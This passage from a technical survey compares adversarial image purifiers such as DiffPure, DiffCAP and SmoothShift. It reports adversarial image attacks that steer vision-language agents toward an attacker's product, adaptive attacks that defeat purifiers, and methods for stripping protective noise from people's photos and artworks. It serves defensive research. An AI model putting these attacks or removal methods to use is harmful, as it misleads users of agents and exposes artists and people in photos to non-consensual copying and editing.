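Filters for spam, phishing and illegal images face the hardest case, because a sender can keep submitting the same image until one purification fails. Anyone who publishes a web page for AI agents to read can also keep changing its images. A login system can block a user after about ten failures, which limits resubmission but doesn't stop an attacker from preparing the image in advance on a copy of the system. In all these cases, the operator should judge a corrector by how well it performs under adaptive attacks and repeated purification.

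Collaert and colleagues think an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier is more realistic for many deployments. Attackers can download a public classifier and compute perturbations for it, but may have little access to the complete system. The assumption that they don't know about the purifier is weaker once the purifier is well known or an operator announces its use.

Tests with ready-made attacks are the relevant ones for an old dataset, as for the archivist's files, if the people who made the images didn't anticipate the correction. This doesn't apply to a dataset that still collects pictures from the web, because someone can add images built to survive the cleaning.

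A corrector that is unsafe in a filter, where attackers can adapt to it, may still be the best choice for cleaning an old dataset. The non-random version of FlowPure failed almost completely against an adaptive attacker, but it had the highest accuracy on ready-made PGD images from CIFAR-10 and didn't harm clean ones. It works best when it is trained on the same attack that was used on the dataset. With a version trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes very small ℓ2 changes, the classifier labelled 75.51% of Carlini–Wagner images from CIFAR-100 correctly but only 28.67% of PGD images. DiffPure, which can be used without knowing the attack, averaged 60.03% on the same PGD images, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 80.73% to 61.65%. A curator who doesn't know how the images were altered therefore has to weigh the damage to clean images against the risk of leaving the attack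 in place.

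## Corrected images as input to vision-language models and agents

A corrected image may also go to a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a text prompt and writes a reply. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about them, and operate a computer from screenshots. These uses test a corrector more strictly than classification does, because a classifier needs only the details that affect the label. Someone who corrects a photograph of a bus for a vision-language model doesn't know whether the next question will be about the vehicle, the passengers or the route number, so the correction should preserve all of them.

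Text is especially easy to damage because only a few pixels separate a 3 from an 8. *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models often replace damaged text with convincing but wrong characters. *Unified Diffusion Transformer for High-fidelity Text-Aware Image Restoration* (2025) attributes this to the models' lack of explicit knowledge of language. These errors are more serious than redrawn fur, which may pass for the original, because a wrong character can change a price. PSNR barely changes if the text covers a small part of the picture, so legibility needs a separate test in which a model reads the text and a tester checks the answers.

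When a model operates a computer, a misread image can lead to a wrong action. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) altered one product photo in a mock web shop by at most 8/255. Agents then chose that product 83.7% of the time on average, up from about 20%.

### How DiffCAP chooses the amount of noise

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image. DiffCAP, which Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, sets the amount for each image by monitoring its CLIP embedding, the list of numbers with which CLIP represents a whole picture. The method has four steps:

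1. Compute the embedding of the attacked image.
2. Add a little noise, raising the diffusion time by 0.01, and compute the embedding again.
3. Compare the last two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. If it is below a threshold τ, go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and remove the noise with a diffusion model.

To set τ, Fu and colleagues add noise to 100 clean images and their attacked versions. At first, the embeddings of the two groups change at different rates. When the rates become statistically indistinguishable, the average cosine for the clean images becomes τ, which was 0.96 in their tests.

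They also prove that enough noise makes the true class the most likely label again. The noise must have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma > \frac{2\lVert\epsilon_a\rVert_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

where ε_a is the perturbation. CLIP must give a noisy copy of the clean image its true label with probability at least p₁, and any other label with probability at most p₂. This guarantee doesn't cover DiffCAP as people would use it. Suppose an attack changes every value of a 224-by-224 image by 2 steps, and p₁ and p₂ are 0.99 and 0.01. The formula then requires noise of about 330 steps. DiffCAP usually stops before a diffusion time of 0.075, where the noise is about 33 steps. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

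### Captions, questions and labels

The table gives some of the results, first for clean images and then for images attacked at 4/255. The attacks did not account for the correction. The first three tasks use LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and the last uses CLIP as a classifier. CIDEr scores a caption by its overlap with human-written captions, and can exceed 100. The other scores are percentages. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions about the text in them. JPEG-DL is a trainable form of JPEG compression, and CLIPure corrects CLIP's embedding without producing a picture.

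| Correction | COCO captions, CIDEr | VQAv2 | TextVQA | ImageNet-R labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 | 87.9 / 0.0 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 / 77.2 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 34.6 / 21.1 | 87.8 / 16.4 |
| CLIPure | 115.1 / 3.4 | 73.3 / 2.1 | 36.1 / 1.4 | 87.7 / 84.6 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 105.0 | 67.3 / 66.0 | 20.9 / 22.2 | 81.0 / 79.7 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 116.9 | 70.3 / 68.5 | 28.3 / 28.9 | 87.2 / 81.1 |

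CLIPure ranked first at recovering labels but was almost useless for captioning images and answering questions about them. It corrects only the single embedding that CLIP uses for classification, while LLaVA uses many embeddings, each for a small patch of the image.

DiffCAP did better than DiffPure on every task, but it still damaged text in images. Purifying clean images with DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's score by about 6% on general questions and 24% on questions about text. The scores on purified attacked images were not much lower, so the purifier caused nearly all of the loss. JPEG-DL preserved text in clean images much better but removed less of the attack.

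DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image, roughly half as long as DiffPure. But for attacks above 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum diffusion time of 0.04. The stopping rule evidently did not reliably add enough noise on its own, and an operator seldom knows whether an attack is strong enough to need the minimum.

DiffCAP was also tested against an adaptive attack at 8/255. The attack used BPDA, which computes gradients through a stand-in for the purifier, and averaged them over three purifier runs. LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO was 114.9 under this attack, compared with 122.2 for purified clean images. The test probably overstates DiffCAP's robustness, because the attack used the simplest stand-in, which returns its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that this stand-in works well for JPEG and blurring but poorly for diffusion purifiers, which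 change even clean images considerably.

### Image quality and the CLIP score

Fu and colleagues attacked images at 4/255, purified them, and compared the results with the clean originals. The last four columns give the model attacked and the source of the images. OpenFlamingo is another vision-language model.

| Measure | Purifier | OpenFlamingo, COCO | OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | LLaVA, COCO | LLaVA, Flickr30k |
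|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, dB | DiffPure | 24.27 | 23.44 | 25.41 | 24.59 |
| PSNR, dB | DiffCAP | 29.03 | 28.21 | 29.76 | 29.08 |
| LPIPS | DiffPure | 0.296 | 0.298 | 0.304 | 0.306 |
| LPIPS | DiffCAP | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| CLIP score | DiffPure | 0.871 | 0.865 | 0.849 | 0.837 |
| CLIP score | DiffCAP | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.893 | 0.884 |

DiffCAP's output is clearly closer to the originals than DiffPure's. The table leaves out the attacked images before purification, but their PSNR must be at least 36.1 dB because the attack is limited to 4/255. DiffCAP's best result is more than 6 dB lower, so by this measure DiffCAP, like DiffPure, leaves images further from the originals than the attack did.

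The CLIP score needs more care, because the name covers several measures. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it to judge how well a caption fits a picture without using captions written by people. CLIP converts the picture and the caption into embeddings u and v, and the score depends on their cosine:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The score in the table above apparently compares the embeddings of the purified and clean pictures. Fu and colleagues also use a CLIP score to compare a model's reply with the sentence an attacker wanted it to produce, so a lower score is better. With MiniGPT-4, this second score averaged 0.763 under attack, 0.435 after DiffCAP and 0.419 for clean images.

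The comparison between pictures is partly circular. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP to process images, so an attack on them distorts CLIP's features, and DiffCAP uses CLIP's embeddings to choose its noise level. A high score mainly shows that purification has repaired those features, and is weak evidence that the visible details are right. The table also includes no images from TextVQA, where purification did the most harm. The comparison between two texts is safer because the encoder that produces the score never processes the perturbed pixels.

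An attacker could also target the similarity score, as with LPIPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) shows that CLIP encoders trained on attacked images give similarity scores that are harder to manipulate. A tester could use such an encoder, preferably one that isn't part of the purifier or the attacked model.

The CLIP score and the accuracy of answers can also lead to different conclusions. In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a purifier from a diffusion model that edits images according to written instructions. They trained it on pairs of attacked and clean images to remove adversarial noise when instructed. A language model then adds a protective phrase to the user's question. The table gives results for attacks that were not in the purifier's training data.

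| Model and attack | Correction | Caption CLIP score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, TRANSFER | None | 64.94 | 37.09% |
| BLIP-2, TRANSFER | DiffPure | 78.41 | 36.42% |
| BLIP-2, TRANSFER | CoDefend, purifier only | 83.25 | 39.07% |
| BLIP, VLATTACK | None | 77.08 | 50.42% |
| BLIP, VLATTACK | CoDefend, purifier only | 76.58 | 58.82% |
| BLIP, VLATTACK | CoDefend, with added phrase | 77.26 | 50.42% |

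On BLIP-2, DiffPure raised the caption score by 13 points, while question-answering accuracy fell slightly. On BLIP, the added phrase raised the caption score slightly but cancelled the whole gain in accuracy. A caption requires only the main content of a picture, so the caption can recover while the details needed to answer a particular question are still wrong.

Training on pairs preserved clean images better. CoDefend lowered LLaVA's caption score on clean images from 95.13 to 90.96, while DiffPure lowered it to 79.48. But Zhu and colleagues tested only ready-made attacks. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken CoDefend, possibly only because nobody has tried hard enough.

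### Better answers from a noisier picture

F3, the method of Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, improves a model's answers by making the picture noisier. It uses the model's attention weights, which show how much each part of the picture contributes to the first word of the reply. An attack distorts these weights. Random noise on the attacked image seldom restores the right answer, but it moves the weights closer to those of the clean image. F3 therefore takes the weights of a randomly disturbed copy x^R as a target and adjusts the attacked image x′ towards them:

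$$x^p = x' - \beta\,w \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\lVert A(x') - A(x^R)\rVert_2\big)$$

A gives the attention weights, β is the largest permitted change, and w, between 0 and 1, is larger for pixels with a stronger influence. The best results came from β = 32/255, four times the usual limit for an attack. With one model on VQAv2, an attack cut the score from 75.95 to 24.88, and F3 raised it to 54.74. However, F3 also lowered the score on clean images from 75.95 to 63.26.

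F3 improves label recovery, which here means getting correct answers, but makes image quality worse. Its output is also hard to reuse. The attention weights depend on both the question and the image, so each new question requires a new correction, and the corrected image suits only the model that supplied the weights.

F3 also harms text in images. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) found that F3 lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on clean TextVQA images from 48.61 to 31.58. The paper's own method, SmoothShift, smooths the image slightly and then shifts, rotates or scales it. LLaVA's encoder cuts a picture into patches 14 pixels wide, and attacks depend on how the pixels line up with those patches. In one example, shifting an attacked image by three pixels restored the right answer, but shifting it by 14, which moves whole patches, did not. With SmoothShift, the clean TextVQA score was 45.78.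 Under a ready-made 4/255 attack, SmoothShift raised the score from 10.92 to 42.42, while F3 raised it only to 21.20. Mild processing can therefore preserve text well, at least when the attacker doesn't expect it.

### Web pages and photographs at full resolution

Most diffusion purifiers work on images of 256 by 256 pixels, much smaller than a screenshot. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests purifiers designed for classifiers as protection for an agent. The main agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with downloadable weights. The agent answers TextVQA questions about photographs at their original resolution, and picks a requested product from five on a web page of 960 by 540 pixels. Each task is a single decision, so the tests don't show how errors build up over a long series of actions.

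The AgenticPure protocol compares two ways of fitting a large image to a purifier with a small input size. One shrinks the whole image to 256 by 256 pixels, which reduces each product photo on the web page from 176 by 176 pixels to about 47 by 83. The other cuts the image into overlapping 256 by 256 tiles, purifies each at full resolution, and blends the edges.

Lin and colleagues also purified each image several times and combined the results, for example by a vote. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy on clean images, in percentage points. Divide and Conquer, by Pei and colleagues, adds more noise where a network's activations are strong. Lin and colleagues ran it with its original 200 denoising evaluations and in a version with four. SSNI estimates a noise level for each image.

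| Purifier | Combination on TextVQA | Loss on TextVQA | Loss on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, 4 evaluations, shrunk | Vote of 8 | 35.7 | 16.5 |
| Divide and Conquer, 4 evaluations, tiled | Vote of 20 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Divide and Conquer, 4 evaluations, tiled | Average score of 4 | 10.8 | – |
| Divide and Conquer, 200 evaluations, tiled | Average score of 4 | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| SSNI, tiled | Vote of 10 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
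| DiffCAP, tiled | Vote of 8 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

Shrinking the image made much of the text unreadable, and tiling avoided most of that loss. With the same purifier, the text score fell by 4.0 points when a vote combined the results of several runs, and by 10.8 points when their scores were averaged. Different runs damage different letters, so a vote can outweigh the errors. But a vote produces only an answer, so the average score is the better guide for someone who wants to keep one corrected image. Twenty runs also take about 28 seconds per photograph, which is slow for an agent that needs a new screenshot after every action.

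Tiling instead of shrinking helped a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by about as many points, but the remaining loss was much larger. Shrinking lowered the model's TextVQA score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than tiling did, so tiling must still have lowered it by about 26 points. Tiling alone therefore doesn't guarantee that every model can read the text.

### Which purifiers withstood the attacks

On the web pages, the attacker changed the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose that product. Changes this large are visible, but people could still recognise the products. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier. Lin and colleagues prepared eight attacks on each page. Five used broad, smooth patterns, and three were built to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur. A purifier's score on each page was its worst result across the eight attacks.

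They also ran an adaptive attack through each purifier, with exact gradients for the diffusion methods. The table gives accuracy on 60 pages, except that the adaptive figures for SSNI and DiffCAP come from only 20 pages. On those 20 pages, SSNI's accuracy before the adaptive attack was 45.0% and DiffCAP's was 25.0%.

| Correction | Loss on clean pages | Worst of eight attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
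| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% | Not tested |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| Diffusion, fixed t* = 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide and Conquer, 4 evaluations | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Divide and Conquer was more than twice as accurate as JPEG compression when both did the same harm to clean pages. On 273 further pages, its accuracy was 83.2%, while no simple method that did similar harm to clean pages exceeded 44.0%. Very strong compression narrowed the gap but did more harm to clean pages.

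DiffCAP hardly helped. Without correction, the attacks made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages, so accuracy was at most 28%. With DiffCAP, accuracy was between 28% and 35% across five versions of its stopping rule, which used different encoders and thresholds. The stopping rule probably caused the failure, because it checks whether the embedding has stopped changing, and an embedding can be stable and still wrong. A coding error is unlikely, since Lin and colleagues' version matched DiffCAP's published classification results to within a point.

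SSNI also added too little noise, because its estimator does not distinguish a smooth perturbation from ordinary image content. A fixed noise level that did the same harm on clean images reached 75.0% accuracy, 18 points higher than SSNI. Removing the mask from Divide and Conquer lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. On these pages, the overall amount of noise mattered much more than estimating the attack's location or strength.

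The accuracy figures under adaptive attack are upper limits. When Lin and colleagues continued the attack for longer on 20 pages, accuracy with fixed noise fell from 95% to 80%, while Divide and Conquer lost only 2.5 points. They did not repeat this check for the version with 80.8% accuracy, so its large lead is uncertain.

The ranking changed with fainter attacks. On 126 TextVQA photographs attacked at 8/255, the score was 22.8 without correction, 60.6 with DiffCAP, 84.7 with SSNI and 87.6 with Divide and Conquer. JPEG at quality 20 scored 66.9, but this fell to 57.1 after Lin and colleagues added an attack prepared for qualities as low as 10. The first attacks were prepared only for qualities of 60 and above, which partly explains why compression had seemed stronger. Likewise, accuracy with JPEG and blur was 95% or more against Seip and Hein's attack, but about 30% against the attacks built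 to survive processing.

Lin and colleagues also found that the decision usually depends on one small part of the image. When they blanked out the requested product's photo, accuracy fell to 21%, about chance level. On TextVQA, attacks confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for attacks on an equal area without text. Purification does its damage in the same places. Purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, so a corrector can't protect the text or the products by leaving the background unpurified.

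The agent could also choose the right product from an image that was still perturbed. For the smooth attacks, a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy remained in the product photo after Divide and Conquer. A person would probably still see the disturbance in such an image, and another model might still misread it. Lin and colleagues did not report PSNR, LPIPS or human ratings for the purified pages.

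## Correcting images whose quality score was attacked

A no-reference quality metric can score a corrected image when the original isn't available. But an attacker can target the metric by changing an image so that its score rises even though it looks no better. Correction then has to restore the score as well as the image, and it isn't obvious what the restored score should be.

### How the metrics work and who uses them

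Developers train most of these metrics to predict a photograph's mean opinion score, the average rating people gave it, from its pixels. Some metrics are neural networks, while older ones such as BRISQUE compute hand-designed statistics and learn only how to turn them into a score. Testers usually measure how well a metric agrees with people using the Spearman rank correlation (SROCC), which is 1 if the metric puts images in the same order as people do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

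Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of Image Quality*, list several reasons to inflate quality scores. Microsoft's Bing has used quality metrics to rank image search results, and public benchmarks use them to compare compression and denoising software. The video encoder libaom has an option that sharpens video to raise its score on one popular metric. Gushchin, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2025), in *Adversarial Purification for No-Reference Image-Quality Metrics*, add that streaming services use such metrics to control video delivery, so an inflated score can waste bandwidth.

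### Raising the score without improving the picture

The attack uses the same gradients as an attack on a classifier, but raises the metric's score m instead of a loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; m(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dist}(x,\,x+\delta) \le \varepsilon$$

*Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes an early attack that computes one noise pattern and adds it to any image to raise its quality score, so the attacker doesn't need a new perturbation for each image.

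Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, used people to check that their changes to images were invisible. They attacked four metrics. For each combination of metric and visibility measure, they made 32 versions of each of 12 photographs, with changes ranging from faint to strong. Fifteen people viewed each version and its original one after the other and said whether they differed. The team kept the version that changed the score most among those judged identical to the original. Before the attack, the metrics' SROCC with human ratings was between 0.90 and 0.97. On the 12 photographs and their attacked versions together, it fell to between −0.18 and 0.24.

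These images seldom worked against metrics they were not built to attack. SROCC stayed above 0.8 in 43 of 48 such tests. A perturbation aimed at a classifier is therefore unlikely to accidentally raise a quality score much. The greater danger when comparing correctors is that a developer has tuned one to the metric. When Zhang and colleagues changed images only to maximise a metric's score, all four metrics gave higher scores to pictures with obvious, ugly distortions. A corrector trained to raise such a score could learn to add similar distortions.

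### Corrections tested on the Linearity metric

In *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024) tested 16 corrections against ten attacks. They report results mainly for Linearity, a neural metric chosen because it is moderately hard to attack. Most of the attacks were either versions of the fast gradient sign method or methods that hide the changes in textured areas or fine detail. One, AdvCF, adjusts the colours of the whole picture without limiting the size of the change.

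They define the goal of correction as

$$\min_f \; \big|m(f(x')) - m(x)\big| + \lambda\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, f(x')\big)$$

where x′ is the attacked image, f the corrector and λ the weight given to the picture's closeness to the original. They measured the two parts separately:

$$\text{Gain score} = \frac{|m(x) - m(f(x'))|}{m(x)}, \qquad \text{Quality score} = \frac{\mathrm{PSNR}}{100} + \frac{\mathrm{SSIM}}{2}$$

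A gain score of 0.1 means the corrected image's score is off by 10%, so lower is better. The published quality scores fit PSNR/160, not PSNR/100, so the table below gives PSNR and SSIM themselves. SROCC compares Linearity's scores before the attack with its scores after correction, without human ratings. All figures are averages over clean and attacked images.

| Correction | PSNR, dB | SSIM | Gain score | SROCC |
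|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 12.4 | 0.162 | 0.077 | 0.728 |
| JPEG | 31.4 | 0.859 | 0.099 | 0.725 |
| Gaussian blur | 29.0 | 0.887 | 0.138 | 0.471 |
| MPRNet, a restoration network | 32.5 | 0.900 | 0.179 | 0.611 |
| Real-ESRGAN, a restoration network | 29.9 | 0.899 | 0.360 | 0.562 |
| DiffPure | 31.2 | 0.866 | 0.093 | 0.746 |
| DiffPure, then sharpening | 31.6 | 0.870 | 0.082 | 0.750 |
| DiffPure, with edges from the attacked image | 32.2 | 0.878 | 0.195 | 0.480 |

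The JPEG row is doubtful because the paper gives the same figures for shrinking and re-enlarging the image. The table also has no row for uncorrected attacked images.

Flipping the image restored the quality score best but removed none of the perturbation. The flipped image has a low PSNR only because its pixels have moved, and flipping it back would bring back the whole attack. Like the label vote over JPEG copies, flipping improves the model's output without cleaning the image.

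MPRNet came closest to the original pixels, but its gain score was about twice DiffPure's. Copying the edges back from the attacked image similarly raised DiffPure's PSNR by 1 dB but doubled the error in the score. Gushchin and colleagues suggest that Linearity relies heavily on edges. The copied edges also contain whatever perturbation the attack put there.

A low gain score can also result from two errors that cancel out. Gaussian blur restored scores better under strong attacks than under weak ones, and did badly on clean images. Blurring makes an image worse and lowers its score, which can offset inflation from the attack that the blur didn't remove. The sharpened version of DiffPure may benefit from the reverse effect, with sharpening offsetting the drop in score that DiffPure causes by softening images.

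Gushchin and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on 200 images altered by AdvCF, the colour attack. The network learned to undo only that kind of change, so it was the best correction against AdvCF but had the worst gain score overall, 0.409.

In the 2025 paper, Gushchin and colleagues also tested the metrics MetaIQA and SPAQ, and again found DiffPure the best overall choice. They also collected 72,425 answers from 2,897 people who compared corrected pictures. For each answer, a person chose the better-looking of two pictures made from the same original and the same attack but with different corrections. According to the 2024 study, people preferred the output of Real-ESRGAN, MPRNet and the DiffPure methods.

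Real-ESRGAN's popularity is hard to reconcile with its poor gain score. Its output may have kept much of the attack's effect on the metric while looking good to people. Or Real-ESRGAN may have made some pictures look better than the originals, in which case a higher score would be correct. The human comparison can't show which explanation is right, because people compared corrections with each other and not with the originals.

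### Which score is correct

When an attack adds faint noise to a photograph of a dog, the correct label is still "dog", but the photograph's quality drops if people can see the noise. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph attacked at 8/255, a standard noise limit for attacks on classifiers, in which the content is intact but the noise is plainly visible. Correcting the image then changes its quality again.

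Suppose people would rate a photograph 60 out of 100. An attack adds faint noise that lowers this rating to 57 but raises the metric's score to 85. A corrector removes the noise but also softens some detail, so people would rate the result 52. An archivist who wants to know how good the original was needs the 60, a search engine that displays the attacked image needs the 57, and a website that publishes the corrected image needs the 52. The gain score always uses the metric's score on the original as its target. If that score was 60 and the metric gives the corrected image 52, the gain score includes a 13% error even though the metric matches people's rating.

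*Guardians of Image Quality* uses several targets. One measure, like the gain score, compares the corrected image with the original, but divides the difference by the metric's range. Another compares it with the corrected version of the clean image:

$$D = \frac{|m(f(x')) - m(x)|}{\text{range of } m}, \qquad D^{(D)} = \frac{|m(f(x')) - m(f(x))|}{\text{range of } m}$$

The second formula removes the corrector's own effect on the score and measures only what remains of the attack. It isn't enough by itself, because a corrector that turned every image into the same grey square would get a perfect score of zero.

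The benchmark also compares the metrics' scores with people's ratings of the original photographs. The table gives averages over seven metrics and 14 attacks. The adaptive attacks used gradients computed through the correction. DiffJPEG is a differentiable version of JPEG, so gradients can be computed through it.

| Correction | SROCC, clean | D, ready-made attacks | SROCC, ready-made | D, adaptive attacks | SROCC, adaptive |
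|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60.3% | 0.453 | – | – |
| Flipping | 0.768 | 9.8% | 0.710 | 88.3% | 0.356 |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 16.8% | 0.693 | 55.7% | 0.567 |
| DiffJPEG | 0.729 | 11.9% | 0.703 | 32.4% | 0.651 |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 17.5% | 0.549 | 27.6% | 0.466 |

Flipping the image failed when the attacker planned for it. DiffPure had a smaller score error than DiffJPEG under adaptive attack, but the scores after DiffJPEG ranked the images more as people did. Results varied widely between metrics and attacks, so small differences between the averages mean little.

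DiffPure did much worse here than in the study of Linearity, and most of its loss appeared on unattacked images. Some photographs in the benchmark were poor before anyone attacked them. A purifier that removes an attacker's noise probably also removes camera noise, which is one of the flaws the metric is meant to detect. The metric could then rate the purified picture correctly and still disagree with people's ratings of the original. Finding out how often this happens would require people to rate the purified pictures.

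The benchmark also measured closeness to the original, using SSIM plus PSNR/40. The attacked images averaged 1.93 and no correction exceeded 1.77, so the corrected images were less similar to the originals than the attacked images were. Liu and Wei found the same when they used diffusion purification on images attacked to fool a classifier.

### Training a metric without an exact target

Adversarial training changes the metric instead of the image, but it needs a correct score for each attacked image. To get one, some developers lower the original image's human rating according to the attacked image's SSIM or LPIPS. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, object that rating scales differ between datasets and that the measure used for the adjustment may itself be vulnerable to attack.

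Their alternative uses the order of the images' ratings. Each training batch contains some clean images, called anchors, whose scores the metric already predicts well. The training penalises the metric if an attacked image scores above the nearest anchor that people rated higher, or below the nearest one rated lower. They prove that the largest error is at most the sum of three quantities: the error on the anchors, the rating gap to the nearest anchors, and the largest violation of the order. In their example on a ten-point scale, these are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1, which limits the error to 0.45 points. But the proof still assumes that the rating from before the attack is correct, so it applies only when the perturbation is nearly invisible.

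*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) trains the metric to have smaller gradients and so needs no rating for the attacked image. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the score changes by at most about

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x m(x) \rVert_1$$

which is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The approximation holds for small changes. A metric with very small gradients could also become insensitive to real flaws, so its agreement with people needs checking too.

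### Choosing measures that are harder to game

*Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) found all 15 no-reference metrics it tested vulnerable to attack, although some, including MetaIQA, were more resistant. A high score from one of these metrics is weak evidence of image quality if anyone had a reason to inflate it.

Comparing the corrected picture with its original is safer, but attacks can still distort the scores of neural metrics that use the original. In the *BiRQA* tests, AutoAttack at 8/255 cut the SROCC of LPIPS from 0.893 to 0.239 and of the newer TOPIQ from 0.938 to 0.269. The SROCC of the adversarially trained version of BiRQA fell less, from 0.941 to 0.597.

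PSNR and SSIM are harder to exploit. One reason is that PSNR rises only if the pixel values move closer to the original on average, so raising it means repairing at least that kind of error. The 2024 purification study partly attributes the difficulty to a lack of usable gradients, but this is a weaker explanation because Zhang and colleagues computed gradients through SSIM for their attacks.

When there is no original to compare against, a tester can add a second no-reference metric of a different design. Attacks on one metric often fail on others, so a large disagreement between the two is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an attack may affect both scores. *SEGA* (2025) presents an attack designed to carry over between metrics, and one of the attacks on Linearity uses another no-reference metric, NIQE, to limit its changes. The second metric should also have played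 no part in training the corrector or choosing its settings.

Human raters are the best check on appearance, and a small sample can show whether a metric's ranking is believable. The raters should see the uncorrected image among the choices. They should also see the original so they can judge whether the content is intact.

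## Removing protective noise so that images can be edited or used for training

Some people add slight adversarial perturbations to their own photographs or paintings before posting them. These protective perturbations, as researchers call them, are meant to make a generative model produce broken results when someone uses it to edit the picture or copy the face or style. Removing them makes the picture more usable, but goes against the owner's wishes.

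The order of moves also differs from cases in which an attacker could study the corrector. The owner has to choose a perturbation before publishing and can't change it in copies that other people have downloaded. Someone who wants to remove it can try several methods, including ones invented later, and keep the best result. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main difference from ordinary adversarial attacks.

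### How the protection works

Most protections target Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. Its encoder compresses a picture into a smaller code, a diffusion model works on the code, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. One form of PhotoGuard, an early protection, moves the code towards that of an unrelated target, such as a plain grey image:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2$$

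E is the encoder and z_target is the target's code. The altered code is missing much of what the picture shows, so an editing program that starts from it is missing that information too. AdvDM disrupts the denoising instead, and Mist attacks both the encoding and the denoising.

Anti-DreamBooth protects faces against DreamBooth, a method that trains a generator further on a few photographs of one person until it can draw that person in new scenes. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, write the goal of such protections in this form:

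$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \min_\theta\ L(\theta, x+\delta)$$

Before training begins, the image owner wants to choose a perturbation that will keep the training loss L high even after someone adjusts the generator's weights θ to lower it. Adversarial training reverses this order, because the perturbation is chosen in response to the network's weights.

The usual budget for protective noise is 16/255, four times the standard one for ImageNet classifiers, and the noise is often visible. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes stripes and semi-transparent patterns on protected faces.

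### The dispute over publishing removal methods

Artists who don't want a model to imitate their work rely on this protection, as do people whose faces could appear in fake or sexual images without their consent. Even imperfect protection helps them if it makes misuse slower or more expensive, and a published removal method can harm them directly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that showing the weaknesses of existing protections could encourage abuse, though others had already reported those weaknesses.

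Researchers who test removal argue that image owners need to know how little protection the noise guarantees. Chen and colleagues say that current protections give "a false sense of security", which could lead someone to post a photograph they would otherwise have kept private. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue similarly and recommend combining protective noise with records of an image's origin and enforcement by platforms. Kim and colleagues add that one unprotected copy online is enough to defeat the protection, and that the noise does not prevent editing by hand.

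Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, write from the viewpoint of someone training the generator. They call the protections attacks and describe the protected pictures as contaminated data that waste computing power. Yet three of the researchers had earlier helped create Anti-Diffusion, one of the protections their method removes.

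The argument that protection makes misuse harder is weaker if removing the protection takes no skill. One removal method that Chen and colleagues tested uses only ordinary smoothing filters. Zhao and colleagues gave protected pictures to five current editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, without removing the noise first. They report that all five edited the pictures about as well as unprotected ones, although the paper shows only examples and no scores. Someone using such a system may never notice that a picture was protected.

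### Scoring the cleaned image by what a generator makes of it

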